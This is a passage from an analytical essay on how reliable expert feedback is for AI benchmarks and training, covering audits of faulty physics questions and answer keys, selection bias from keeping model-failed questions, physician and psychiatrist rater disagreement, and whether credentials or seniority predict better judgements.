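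The 86 faulty items are 43% of all 202 questions, nearly three times the organisers' disagreement rate for the whole exam. The students did not examine the 104 questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol had matched the key at least once, so a few more faults may remain among them. The difference between the two rates probably comes partly from definitions, because Ansari and colleagues counted a question as faulty if it lacked an assumption needed to determine the answer, even when the answer was right under the assumption its author had in mind.

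The students may also have been too ready to find fault. Each saw an AI-generated preliminary review along with the question, the key and the model's answer, which could have biased them in the model's favour. Two students reviewed 84 of the 98 questions and disagreed on 24, with one blaming the question or key and the other not. A third review resolved each disagreement. Excluding all 24 disputed questions and the 14 that only one student reviewed would still leave at least 48 that two students judged faulty, or 24% of the 202.

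The team audited five other sets of physics questions. Experts wrote original questions for CMT-Benchmark, on condensed matter theory, and for CritPt, on research-level problems across physics. PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics adapt existing exercises and exams, and physics students proposed the questions in PHYBench.

| Question set | Questions considered | Questions audited | Question or key at fault | Marking at fault | Model wrong |
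|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 50 | 30 | Unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 70 | 56 | 21 | Unknown | 5 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |

The question writers are not to blame for the marking errors. On one PHYBench problem about the tension in a rope, GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), which equals the reference answer, √6P/18. The marking software compared the form of the two expressions and gave the model zero.

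CMT-Benchmark provides the clearest evidence about the experts themselves, because specialists reviewed all 50 questions, whether or not a model had failed them. They found 30 faulty, repaired 29 and dropped one. The reviewers outlined their own approach before reading the author's solution, which is a good way to avoid copying its mistakes. But each question had only one reviewer, who could use AI tools.

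A rate of 60% is surprisingly high for expert work, but many of the faults would cause little trouble in a conversation between colleagues. One question gave four statements about a quantum Ising model, a simplified picture of interacting magnets, but didn't say that the magnets formed a one-dimensional chain. One of the statements is true only for such a chain, and only if the links between magnets are counted in a particular way. The specialist who repaired the question added these details and tightened two other statements, and the number of correct statements in the answer key rose from two to three. A condensed matter physicist would probably have guessed the missing details or asked about them. A model can't ask during training, and it is penalised if it chooses a different, equally reasonable convention.

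Of the three sets of original questions written by experts, CritPt had the largest change in scores. The testing company Artificial Analysis had reported 32% for GPT-5.6-Sol across the 70 problems. The official solutions are secret, so the reviewers solved 56 problems themselves and marked the model against their own answers. It scored 83% with the original wording and 87.5% after the reviewers repaired 19 questions and dropped two, so most of the gap came from the marking.

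The 14 problems that nobody reviewed cannot account for it, because GPT-5.6-Sol would still have scored 66% on the full set if it had failed all of them. Ansari and colleagues suspect faults in the official marking system, as they had found in PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. Wrong answers in the official key could also be a cause, since their method would have bypassed them, and outsiders cannot separate the two causes while the key is secret. Anthropic had also corrected CritPt, using experts' changes to 31 problem statements. Its model Fable 5.1 then scored 88%, although with a different marking procedure.

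### Why these rates are too high for ordinary feedback

HLE's organisers kept questions that models failed, which favours questions with wrong answer keys. When a model solves a problem correctly but the question's author has not, the two answers differ, so the software marks the model wrong and the question goes forward.

Suppose authors submit 1,000 drafts, and 100 have a wrong key. Models "fail" all 100, unless one happens to repeat the author's error. Suppose they also fail 20% of the 900 sound drafts, which is 180 questions. The exam keeps 280 questions in all, and 100 of them, or 36%, have a wrong key, although only 10% of the drafts did. In general, if e is the share of drafts with a wrong key and f is the share of sound drafts that models fail, then

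share of kept questions with a wrong key = e / (e + (1 − e) × f)

HLE's figures suggest that this effect was large. About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts (19%) passed the model test. If each attempt had been a separate draft and every draft with a wrong answer key had passed, an error rate of less than 6% among the drafts would have produced a 30% error rate among those that passed. The true figure is uncertain because question writers could rework one question several times, and each change could introduce a mistake. But their usual error rate could easily have been much lower than the rate FutureHouse found.

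In the physics audits, the team added a second filter by examining only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol appeared to fail. Faulty questions were overrepresented in that group, which is why 88% of the audited HLE questions had something wrong with them. That figure would be badly misleading as an error rate for physicists. The 43% calculated over all 202 questions avoids the bias from this second filter but not from the first.

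Selection can't explain all the faults, because audits have also found many in questions that weren't collected through a contest to defeat models. The Yale-led team found at least 26 faulty questions in a random sample of 100 from PRISM-Physics, and at least 18 in a random sample of 100 from UGPhysics. Adapting exercises for automatic marking probably introduced some of these faults. For example, one PRISM-Physics question asks for an electron's time of flight but gives neither a distance nor any measurement of time, perhaps because these were in an earlier part of the exercise.

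*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) offers a comparison closer to normal research. Its problems are unpublished calculations, chosen to represent the difficult ones that theoretical physicists meet in their work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 right, but several of its answers were first marked wrong. The researchers rechecked them and found that the model was right and the human solutions contained errors. If "several" means three to five, then 6% to 10% of the experts' solutions were wrong, on problems from their own field. This estimate doesn't include any errors that the model and the experts shared.

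These lower rates seem a better guide for a laboratory that pays specialists to write hard questions with exact answers. I expect perhaps 5% to 25% of such items to have a fault in the question or answer key, depending on how strictly the auditor treats missing assumptions. Many everyday tasks are easier. For example, a physician who compares two answers about warfarin and ibuprofen does not have to derive anything new, and can be right without noticing every flaw in either. But the physician's work may get less scrutiny than an HLE question, which had at least one expert review and a public appeal for corrections after release.

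A laboratory could recreate the selection problem in its own training data if it paid experts only for questions that its current model failed. The filter would get worse as the model improved. If 10% of 1,000 drafts still had wrong keys, but the model failed only 5% of the sound ones, the laboratory would keep 100 questions with wrong keys and 45 with correct ones. About 69% of the questions it bought would then have wrong keys, even though the experts were making no more mistakes than before.

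## How often qualified experts disagree

Unlike Humanity's Last Exam, most expert feedback has no answer key to recheck, so the main evidence on its reliability is agreement between raters. One of the largest sets of this evidence comes from HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 grades from 186 of its physicians.

Borgohain and Mariathas define a case as one chatbot answer in one conversation, graded on whether it meets one criterion. At least two graders judged each of the 29,511 cases, and they disagreed on 22.5% of them. That is not unusual for medicine. In a study the paper cites, pathologists reading breast biopsies gave the correct diagnosis about 75% of the time, and only 48% of the time for atypia, a borderline finding.

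HealthBench's physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, against the 64.6% expected by chance at their pass rate of 77.0%. That gives an estimate of kappa:

kappa ≈ (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.36

This estimate is approximate because it assumes that every case had exactly two graders and that one pass rate applies to all physicians and criteria. The result counts as "fair" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale.

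If every criterion has a right verdict, these splits mean that at least 11% of the grades are wrong. If the physicians make mistakes independently and equally often, the error rate is about 13%. Either way, a vendor could not honestly promise an error rate below 5% for this panel on these criteria, even though every member is a physician.

### The physician, the criterion and the case

Borgohain and Mariathas coded grades of "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0 and calculated the variance, a measure of how far the grades spread around their average. It was about 0.18. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much of the variance came from each of three sources.

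Some physicians mark "met" more readily than others, which accounts for 2.4% of the variance. A physician one standard deviation stricter than average marks "met" about 7 percentage points less often. Some criteria are also harder to meet than others, which accounts for another 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% is variation between individual cases that the model can't predict from the physician and the criterion.

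The model has no separate term for the case, so the 81.8% combines disagreement with real differences between answers that both graders noticed. For example, if one answer tells a user with chest pain to call an ambulance and another doesn't, both physicians may mark the first "met" and the second "not met".

When grades are either 0 or 1, the chance that two physicians disagree on a case is twice the variance within that case. By a rough calculation, a disagreement rate of 22.5% therefore implies a variance within cases of 0.1125, or about 62% of the total variance. Differences in how strict the physicians are overall account for 2.4 of those 62 percentage points.

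| Source of variation in the grades | Share |
|---|---|
| Some physicians are stricter than others | 2.4% |
| Some criteria are harder to meet | 15.8% |
| Answers differ, and the physicians agree about it | About 22% |
| Physicians disagree about the particular case | About 60% |

Borgohain and Mariathas treat the whole 81.8% as noise, which overstates the noise, but disagreement over particular cases is still by far the largest source. By the same arithmetic, training that made all the physicians equally strict would reduce disagreement by 0.9 percentage points, which is twice their 0.0043 share of the variance. The panel would still disagree on about 21.6% of cases.

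### Level noise and pattern noise

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of disagreement, level noise and pattern noise. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) summarises the definitions. Level noise is variation in people's average judgements, as when one physician grades more harshly than another overall. Pattern noise is variation in how people react to particular cases. For example, one physician may be strict about bleeding risks and relaxed about vague wording, while a colleague is the reverse, and their average grades can still be identical.

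Some pattern noise is stable because people hold lasting views. The rest is occasion noise, which comes from passing influences such as fatigue or hunger. In HealthBench, level noise is the 2.4%, and the two types of pattern noise together are roughly the 60%.

A vendor can easily find level noise by comparing averages, then retrain or remove the people who stand out. Borgohain and Mariathas tried something similar by dropping the votes of seven outlier physicians, which lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. If the seven had graded an average number of cases and disagreed with colleagues twice as often as everyone else did, dropping their votes would have lowered the rate by about 1.6 points. The much smaller fall suggests that they hardly disagreed with colleagues more often than anyone else did.

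Level noise can be much larger in other fields. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers to invented mental health messages. They first spent 90 minutes together practising and discussing the scales, then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and potential harm.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance in ratings that reflects differences between the answers rather than between raters. For a single psychiatrist, the ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on the factor. All eight values are "poor" on the scale they used, where "fair" starts at 0.40.

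The lowest value was for how clearly an answer stated the limits of an AI. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, because C wanted the chatbot to remind users outright that it was an AI, not a professional. Psychiatrist A was satisfied if the answer didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that A gave a 4.

Both psychiatrists were careful and equally qualified. Jafari and colleagues argue that such disagreements reflect different clinical philosophies, so an average of the scores may match nobody's judgement. This explanation is convincing for the disclaimer. A laboratory has to decide whether it wants chatbots to include one, and writing that decision into the instructions would remove much of this particular gap. But the researchers deliberately chose psychiatrists with different specialties and outlooks, so three psychiatrists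 picked at random might disagree less.

### Missing information

The HealthBench data can also be used to test a common explanation for disagreement, that medicine itself is uncertain. Physicians had separately agreed on labels for many of the conversations. They labeled some as having "reducible" uncertainty, meaning that context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, and others as having only "irreducible" uncertainty, meaning that medicine has no settled answer.

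| Type of conversation | Cases | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Experts disagreed on 28% of cases with missing context or ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% of cases without these problems. The odds of disagreement, meaning the share of cases with disagreement divided by the share without it, were 2.55 times as high. Real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect on disagreement.

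Physicians can agree that a good answer should admit when the evidence on a treatment is mixed, but they may disagree about what a chatbot should do when a user leaves out relevant information. For example, a user might ask whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee without mentioning any other medicines. One physician may expect the chatbot to ask about blood thinners before it says anything else, while another may accept general advice with a warning. They can't tell from their medical training which response the laboratory wants.

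Better-written tasks might therefore reduce disagreement more cheaply than better-qualified graders would. But the effect is limited, since the labels explain only about 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas looked for other patterns and found few. Disagreement was 20.8% in family medicine and 24.1% in emergency medicine, and no two of the 26 specialties differed reliably. Physicians who seemed to be grading within their own specialty disagreed about as often as others. But the researchers inferred each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, so the analysis could easily have missed a real benefit.

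They also tried to predict which cases experts would disagree on. A model that used simple features, such as the length of the answer, ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models that used a numerical representation of the full text did no better than guessing. A laboratory that wanted to buy a third opinion only for disputed cases would therefore first have to pay for two opinions on every case.

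Because 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, most splits are ties, with no majority to suggest who was right. No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences of opinion and how much comes from each physician's judgment varying from one occasion to another.

Occasion noise, where the same expert judges the same case differently at different times, could account for a large part of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked again at biopsies with atypia and agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Dlugos and colleagues describe a survey that asked surgeons the same questions twice. In 12 of 19 test cases, at least a fifth of the responses changed. The surgeons were not erratic about everything, since more than 95% of them agreed with each other on eight of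 nine control cases. But if HealthBench's physicians were as changeable on borderline answers, replacing them with equally changeable colleagues from a higher tier would not help.

### From 71% to 99.8%

Agreement varies far more between tasks than between the specialties in HealthBench. In GDPval, professionals from the relevant occupation compared unlabelled work by models and humans. Patwardhan and colleagues report that each comparison took over an hour on average, yet two professionals agreed only 70.8% of the time. If one judged the work a tie and the other had a clear preference, that counted as half an agreement.

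The 70.8% agreement rate was reported without a kappa, but agreement corrected for chance can't be higher than about 0.42 ((0.708 − 0.5) / 0.5), because under this scoring rule two interchangeable graders choosing at random would agree at least 50% of the time. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell from a human's. A laboratory that wants feedback on its best model therefore has a problem, because experts will find it harder to agree as the answers they compare become more alike. HealthBench has a similar pattern. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones, though this is partly true by definition, since a case with a divided vote counts as borderline.

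Agreement tends to be higher when experts judge whether something is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians agreed on 84.1% of verdicts about whether a model's answer was right, with an average kappa of 0.61. Agreement can vary by criterion even when the same experts rate the same texts. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional support replies. Their kappa was 0.80 for how far a reply soothed the user and 0.40 for how far it endorsed the user's view. With so few replies, the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

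Some studies look more reassuring than they should because they report the reliability of a panel's average. The figure for one expert is lower, and the Spearman-Brown formula connects the two, where k is the number of raters:

ICC of the average = k × ICC of one rater / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC of one rater)

A laboratory that buys one expert's opinion per item gets less reliable feedback than it would from the average of a panel. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), the average of five experts' ratings had an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.94 for diagnoses in Western medicine and 0.75 for instructions on how to take the remedy. For a single expert, the equivalent figures are roughly 0.76 and 0.37. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five clinicians rated models' medical reasoning with an ICC of 0.49 as a panel, or about 0.16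 for a single clinician. In *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing* (2026), the highest single-rater figure for explanatory texts was 0.14 among pathologists and 0.23 among clinicians.

At the other extreme, experts almost always agreed when grading work in a test of AI agents from Google DeepMind. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes 200 tasks that involve blueprints, medical scans, maps and other visual files. Three experts independently graded one piece of work for each of 50 tasks. Any two of them agreed on 99.8% of verdicts (kappa 0.996).

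MKA's rubrics set it apart from the other studies, whose physicians and professionals were as well qualified as MKA's experts. The rubrics average 71 criteria per task, and each criterion states the expected value, tolerance or feature. The grader checks whether a spreadsheet contains a particular total, for example, rather than deciding what a good spreadsheet would look like. The researchers limited the study to the more important criteria, so the figure may not hold for minor formatting points.

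| Source | What the experts judged | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which piece of work is better | 70.8% | At most about 0.42 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether an answer meets a medical criterion | 77.5% | About 0.36 |
| *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* | Whether a clinical answer is correct | 84.1% | 0.61 |
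| Singh and colleagues | Whether the work contains a stated value or feature | 99.8% | 0.996 |

### Whether finer criteria raise agreement

The table suggests that concrete criteria greatly improve agreement, but the studies also differ in field, graders and material. A cleaner test would have the same experts grade the same answers twice, once with broad criteria and once with narrow ones. RubricsTree, a Google system for grading health advice, seems at first to come close to this test. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced broad principles with more than 100 narrow yes-or-no criteria, and kappa rose from 0.431 to 0.787.

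That kappa, however, measures how well an automatic judge agreed with a panel of six experts, only one of whom was a physician, not how well the experts agreed with each other. The result is good evidence that narrow criteria bring a model's grading closer to experts', but only indirect evidence about human graders, who may have different problems with broad criteria.

RubricsTree also compared its software's choice of criteria for each user's question with experts' choices. The experts matched the software 80.6% of the time when they chose from scratch, and 92.7% of the time when they saw its selection and only had to correct it. Seeing the selection may have reminded them of criteria they would have missed, or led them to accept choices they would not have made themselves. The same could happen when a vendor's reviewer reads a contractor's finished grades, so a high approval rate there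 is much weaker evidence than the same rate of agreement between people who worked separately.

In HealthBench, by contrast, finer criteria seem unlikely to raise agreement much. Which criterion the physicians were using explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether they disagreed. They disagreed slightly more when the wording called for a value judgement, but the wording and length measures together explained just 1.2% of the variation. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better rubrics alone will do little to raise agreement.

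Their data can't support a conclusion that strong. HealthBench has only 34 of these shared criteria, and physicians applied each one to many different conversations. The researchers classified about 70% of the items in them as calling for a value judgement. Comparing these criteria with one another can't show what would happen if they were replaced with criteria like MKA's, which are written for a single task and include the expected value. The near-unanimity in MKA suggests that the gain could be large for tasks with a definite result. It would probably be smaller for the psychiatrists, who disagreed about what a good answer is.

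Concrete criteria also take hours of expert work to write, and they make the buyer depend less on the graders and much more on whoever wrote the criteria. For MKA, an expert spent three to eight hours on each task, collecting the files, solving the problem and writing the rubric. A second expert from the same profession then reviewed it. The rubric's author made the difficult judgements in advance, and the graders only applied them. If the author had written down a wrong total, all three graders could have agreed that a correct spreadsheet failed. A careful grader might have noticed the error in the source files, but the graders' task was to grade the work against the rubric. Graders would also have agreed perfectly on the physics question with the impossible answer of −√2.

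### What a small physician effect leaves open

In HealthBench, the physician accounts for only 2.4% of the variance, so graders who are too harsh or too lenient are not much of a problem. Graders who are wrong could still be a problem, because the 2.4% measures differences in how often physicians mark "met", not how often they are right to do so.

A physician who marked "met" at random 77% of the time, without reading the answers, would have the same average as the panel and so add nothing to the physician effect, but would disagree with a typical colleague on 35% of cases. If 40% of the panel graded this way and the others always agreed with each other, the overall disagreement rate would be about 22.5%, the same as HealthBench's, with no physician effect.

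Nothing suggests that this happened, and the 13% disagreement rate on conversations without uncertainty is too low for so many graders to have been answering at random. But a smaller number could go unnoticed. Counting how often each physician disagrees with colleagues on shared cases would probably expose them, but comparing averages would not.

The 2.4% also doesn't measure the value of OpenAI's screening, because all 186 physicians had passed it. They might be similar because the screening removed weak candidates, or because physicians differ little at this task, in which case a stricter and more expensive screen would gain nothing. Distinguishing between these explanations requires people with different credentials to grade the same material. *ClinConsensus* (2026) had two groups of physicians of different seniority grade the same cases.

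## Whether higher credentials predict better judgements

### What a degree signals

A vendor cannot see in advance how well an applicant will judge chatbot answers, so it looks at things it can see, such as a medical degree. The economist Michael Spence modelled this kind of decision in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, a degree can help an employer pick capable people even if the course taught them nothing, as long as capable people need less time, effort or money to get the degree than everyone else does.

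Suppose a place in the top tier would earn a contractor an extra $50,000 over several years. If the required degree costs a capable person the equivalent of $30,000 and a less capable person $80,000, only capable people have a reason to get it. In general, the degree separates the two groups when

cost to capable people < extra pay < cost to less capable people

False credentials break this condition because they make the same label much easier to get. A genuine degree can meet the condition and still select for the wrong ability. Medical school is easier for people who can memorise a lot of biology and stay alert through night shifts. Those abilities help with diagnosis, but they may have little to do with using an AI lab's written instructions to compare two nearly identical chatbot answers.

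Vendors add tests of their own, and the value of a test depends heavily on who applies. As an illustration, suppose 30% of 1,000 applicants are qualified, and a test passes 90% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the others. Then 270 qualified and 70 unqualified people pass, so 79% of those who pass are qualified:

(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

If only 10% of applicants were qualified, the same test would produce a pool that was half unqualified. If 60% were qualified, the pool would be 93% qualified. A well-paid role that attracts thousands of applicants could therefore end up with a weaker pool than an obscure role that uses the same test. A second test with the same pass rates would raise the 79% to 97%, but only if the two tests' errors were unrelated. They might not be, since an unqualified applicant who talks fluently about medicine might pass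 both.

Better screening also can't push the error rate below that of the qualified contractors. Say qualified contractors get 8% of comparisons wrong and unqualified ones get 30% wrong. Hiring everyone would give an error rate of about 23%, hiring those who pass the test about 13%, and perfect screening 8%. These figures are invented too, and the real gain depends on how much worse the unqualified group is at the task.

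### Experts in the field and skilled outsiders

The best evidence that this difference can be large comes from GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues released in 2023. Specialists wrote the questions and tried to make them "Google-proof", meaning hard to answer even with a search engine. Other people who had, or were working towards, a doctorate in the same field then answered them, as did skilled people from outside the field, who had unrestricted web access and spent over 30 minutes per question on average. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the experts got 65% right and the outsiders 34%.

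With four options per question, guessing would score 25%. If everyone either knows the answer or guesses at random, the experts knew the answer to about 53% of the questions and the outsiders to about 12%. Rein and colleagues recruited the outsiders from the experts in the other subjects, so a physicist might try a chemistry question. A vendor with a single tier for doctorates would have put both groups in it. GPQA is therefore strong evidence for matching people to their field, but it provides little evidence on whether a doctorate beats a lower degree in the same field.

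Some of the experts' wrong answers were slips. Their accuracy rises to 74% after discounting mistakes they identified in retrospect. Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark* describes the adjustment the same way, but *Sanity Checks* attributes it to flawed questions. If Rein and colleagues counted the discounted answers as right, slips made up about a quarter of the experts' errors. For the rest, either the expert lacked the knowledge or the question's author was wrong, and the score alone can't show which.

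GPQA uses questions designed to be hard for outsiders, so the gap between experts and outsiders is probably wider than it would be on everyday work. For example, a chemist with a search engine could learn within minutes that ibuprofen and warfarin are a bad combination. The GPQA Diamond subset exaggerates the gap further because it keeps only the 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong.

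GPQA is now obsolete as a test of models. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* describes it as clearly saturated, and Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists a top score of 95.45%, after which the company stopped testing new models on it. An outsider using one of those models could now score far above 34%. The 2023 comparison measures how much training in the field helped people who had only a search engine.

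Matching experts to tasks by discipline may still be too broad. For *ChemExplain* (2026), eight chemists answered 600 questions about research papers they had not seen. At least five of them chose the correct option on 94% of the questions, but two or three were wrong on 414 questions, so average individual accuracy works out to between 65% and 80%. One chemist scored 94.1% on questions from his own area. That is only one person, but the errors also suggest gaps in individual knowledge, because when two or three chemists missed a question, they usually picked different wrong options.

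Experts can score low even on questions that closely match their expertise. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a reference score of 21.1% for human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting. On a similar test about human pathogens, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reports that 31% is enough to beat the median expert, even though each expert answered only questions in their own area. Beam, the model in the report, scored 52% on the first test and 61% on the second. The experts' scores are partly due to very hard questions and strict marking. Neither expert figure comes with a score for less qualified people, so we can't tell how much worse they would have done.

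### Senior and junior members of one profession

Many tiers rank people within one profession, for instance by putting consultants above trainees. The clearest test of such a ranking against known answers is *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), in which four board-certified radiologists and four trainees diagnosed 50 scans. Experts marked the answers without knowing whose they were, giving a full point for the right diagnosis and half a point for a partly correct one. The radiologists averaged 83% and the trainees 45%.

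The true gap may be a little smaller than 38 points. The paper also reports that the trainees scored 57% on CT scans, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which works out at 56% overall, not 45%. The same calculation gives the radiologists 87%, so the gap by these figures is about 30 points. Either gap is large, but Datta and colleagues chose cases to separate novices from experts, each with a single clear diagnosis. A trainee might do as well as a consultant on a routine broken wrist.

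*ClinConsensus* compares physicians of different ranks on a much larger scale, using the kind of grading that AI laboratories buy. Two groups of Chinese physicians graded the same answers by 11 models to 250 cases. They judged each answer on 30 criteria, making 82,500 decisions per group. One group had 90 members, including 80 residents (doctors still in specialist training). The other had 45 members, all attending physicians or higher.

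The researchers measured how well the groups matched with a score called macro-F1. For the verdict "met", the F1 score is

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

Here a is the number of criteria that both groups marked as met, b the number that only the junior group marked as met, and c the number that only the senior group marked as met. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for "not met", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the more common one. A perfect match scores 1. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.706 for answers by Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 for answers by DeepSeek V3.2.

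Macro-F1 is the same whichever group's judgements are treated as correct, so it cannot show which group was right. In an invented example of 100 decisions, both groups say "met" 50 times and "not met" 30 times, only the seniors say "met" 15 times, and only the juniors do so 5 times. Macro-F1 is 0.79 whether the seniors or the juniors were right on all 20 disputed decisions.

The figures hint that senior doctors and residents did not judge these answers very differently. The two groups marked 51.0% and 54.3% of criteria as met. With verdicts that evenly balanced, the average macro-F1 of 0.772 means they disagreed on about 23% of decisions. HealthBench's physicians, who had all passed the same screening, disagreed on 22.5%. If rank had a large effect, the two groups would probably have disagreed more. The cases and criteria differ, so this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the small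 physician effect in HealthBench.

The answers themselves seem to have mattered more. Agreement was lowest on answers that were broadly plausible but only hinted at an emergency threshold, a drug restriction or a follow-up plan, so each grader had to decide whether the hint was enough. Some of the range between models could also come from the graders, since the number of physicians in a group who graded a given model varied from 4 to 31.

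GPT-5.1, which graded the same answers, agreed slightly more with the junior group (0.779) than with the senior one (0.738). This does not show that the residents judged better, because GPT-5.1's verdicts cannot be assumed correct, and it marked only 36.9% of criteria as met, far fewer than either group.

University grading has the same difficulty. *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026) reports two sets of grades for 55 draft research proposals by computer science students in Germany. Junior instructors, who were master's students, graded 43 of the drafts during the semester. A second group later regraded all 55, with PhD researchers grading 47 of them. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to kappa, averaged only 0.20 across 36 criteria.

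Seniority may have little to do with that. Only the first group had instructions to give students the benefit of the doubt, because real grades were at stake. The second group's scores for how well a proposal set out its problem were about 0.3 points lower on a scale from 0 to 2. Either the senior graders had higher standards or they were freer to be strict, and the data don't show which.

Two details in *Exposía* are more informative than the averages. A junior instructor gave one draft 1 point out of 2 for its research question, and a senior instructor gave it 0. Both wrote that the draft lacked a clear research question, so they had noticed the same fault but scored it differently. On another criterion, the right answer was obvious because every submission contained the required metadata. All the disagreements on it came from one grader in the second, mostly senior group, who had misunderstood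 the check.

Many other comparisons between tiers can't test the upper tier because they use its judgements as the answer key. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of machine translation, had 35 professional translators in an expert tier and 82 assessors in a lower one, and treated the translators' labels as correct. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compared only one expert with students and crowd workers and rated the expert's labels as the best, so it couldn't check whether a second expert would have agreed. *Beyond Agreement* (2025) describes researchers who score annotators against expert labels because a consensus can be wrong. That is a sensible reason to distrust a consensus of experts as well as one of novices.

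### Experience, feedback and measured accuracy

Vendors and laboratories also select for years of experience. OpenAI's GDPval experts had an average of 14 years. In medicine, the evidence that experience predicts better performance is poor. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005) reviewed 62 evaluations that compared physicians' knowledge or quality of care with their age or years in practice. Just over half found that performance fell with experience on every outcome measured, and only one found that it rose on every outcome.

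These results do not show that practice makes doctors worse, because many of the evaluations measured whether physicians knew or followed current guidelines, which favours people who trained recently. Older doctors may be better at skills that are harder to measure, such as recognising a patient who is about to deteriorate. But an AI laboratory wants current guidelines applied to a question about drug interactions. For that task, a doctor who qualified five years ago may be a better choice than one with 25 years of practice, in which case ranking by seniority would put them in the wrong order.

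In *Competence in Experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau placed weather forecasters, livestock judges, chess masters and accountants among the experts with good records, and clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and stockbrokers among those with poor ones. Physicians and nurses appeared in both groups, depending on the task. Expertise developed best where problems repeat, where experts judge things rather than human behaviour, and where they soon find out whether they were right.

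A contractor who compares two chatbot answers usually never finds out which was better, and at most hears what a reviewer thought, whereas a weather forecaster finds out the next day whether the forecast was right. The contractor's skill therefore has to come from outside this work. A radiologist who has seen later test results for thousands of scans can apply that experience to a new scan. Hardly anyone has comparable experience of judging how a chatbot should comfort a grieving user, which may be one reason the three psychiatrists in the previous section disagreed so much about good answers.

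Forecasting offers the best example of ranking people without relying on their credentials. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the political scientist Philip Tetlock tested 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and found that a doctorate or long experience made almost no difference to their accuracy. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers later recruited volunteers for a four-year US government tournament with more than 25,000 forecasters. According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), they put the top 2% of their volunteers, whom they called superforecasters, into teams that beat even intelligence agency analysts.

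*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that superforecasters earn the title through measured accuracy on specific, time-bound questions, and that their record may not carry over to messier problems. A vendor could select its top tier in the same way, but it would need questions whose answers can be checked. It could score predictions about whether a country will enter a recession, but no later event will show which of two legal memos was better.

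*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) cites cognitive science research which found that experts see the underlying structure of a problem where novices see its surface, and argues that more raters or more data can't replace that ability. This is convincing for questions like those in GPQA, where a thousand outsiders would mostly add more wrong answers. But the paper also cites a long line of work, beginning with the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, in which simple mechanical rules often predicted outcomes better than clinicians' unstructured judgement. The two findings are compatible if experts are good at knowing what to look for but less good at weighing it consistently. A laboratory might then get more from a specialist who writes criteria than from one who gives overall scores.

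### How the value of a credential depends on the task

Some tasks in professional fields, such as spotting duplicate photographs, don't need a professional. For *CleanPatrick* (2025), crowd workers with medical training looked through skin images for off-topic pictures, near duplicates and wrong diagnostic labels, and three practising dermatologists checked a sample. The dermatologists agreed well with each other on the off-topic pictures and duplicates, but less well on the wrong labels, where medical knowledge ought to help most.

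Checking long documents requires a great deal of patience as well as knowledge of the field. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), PhD students checked claims in AI-written research reports. Each student proposed questions on topics where they had published a peer-reviewed paper as first author, then picked the three reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the students knew they had to pass such tests to get full pay.

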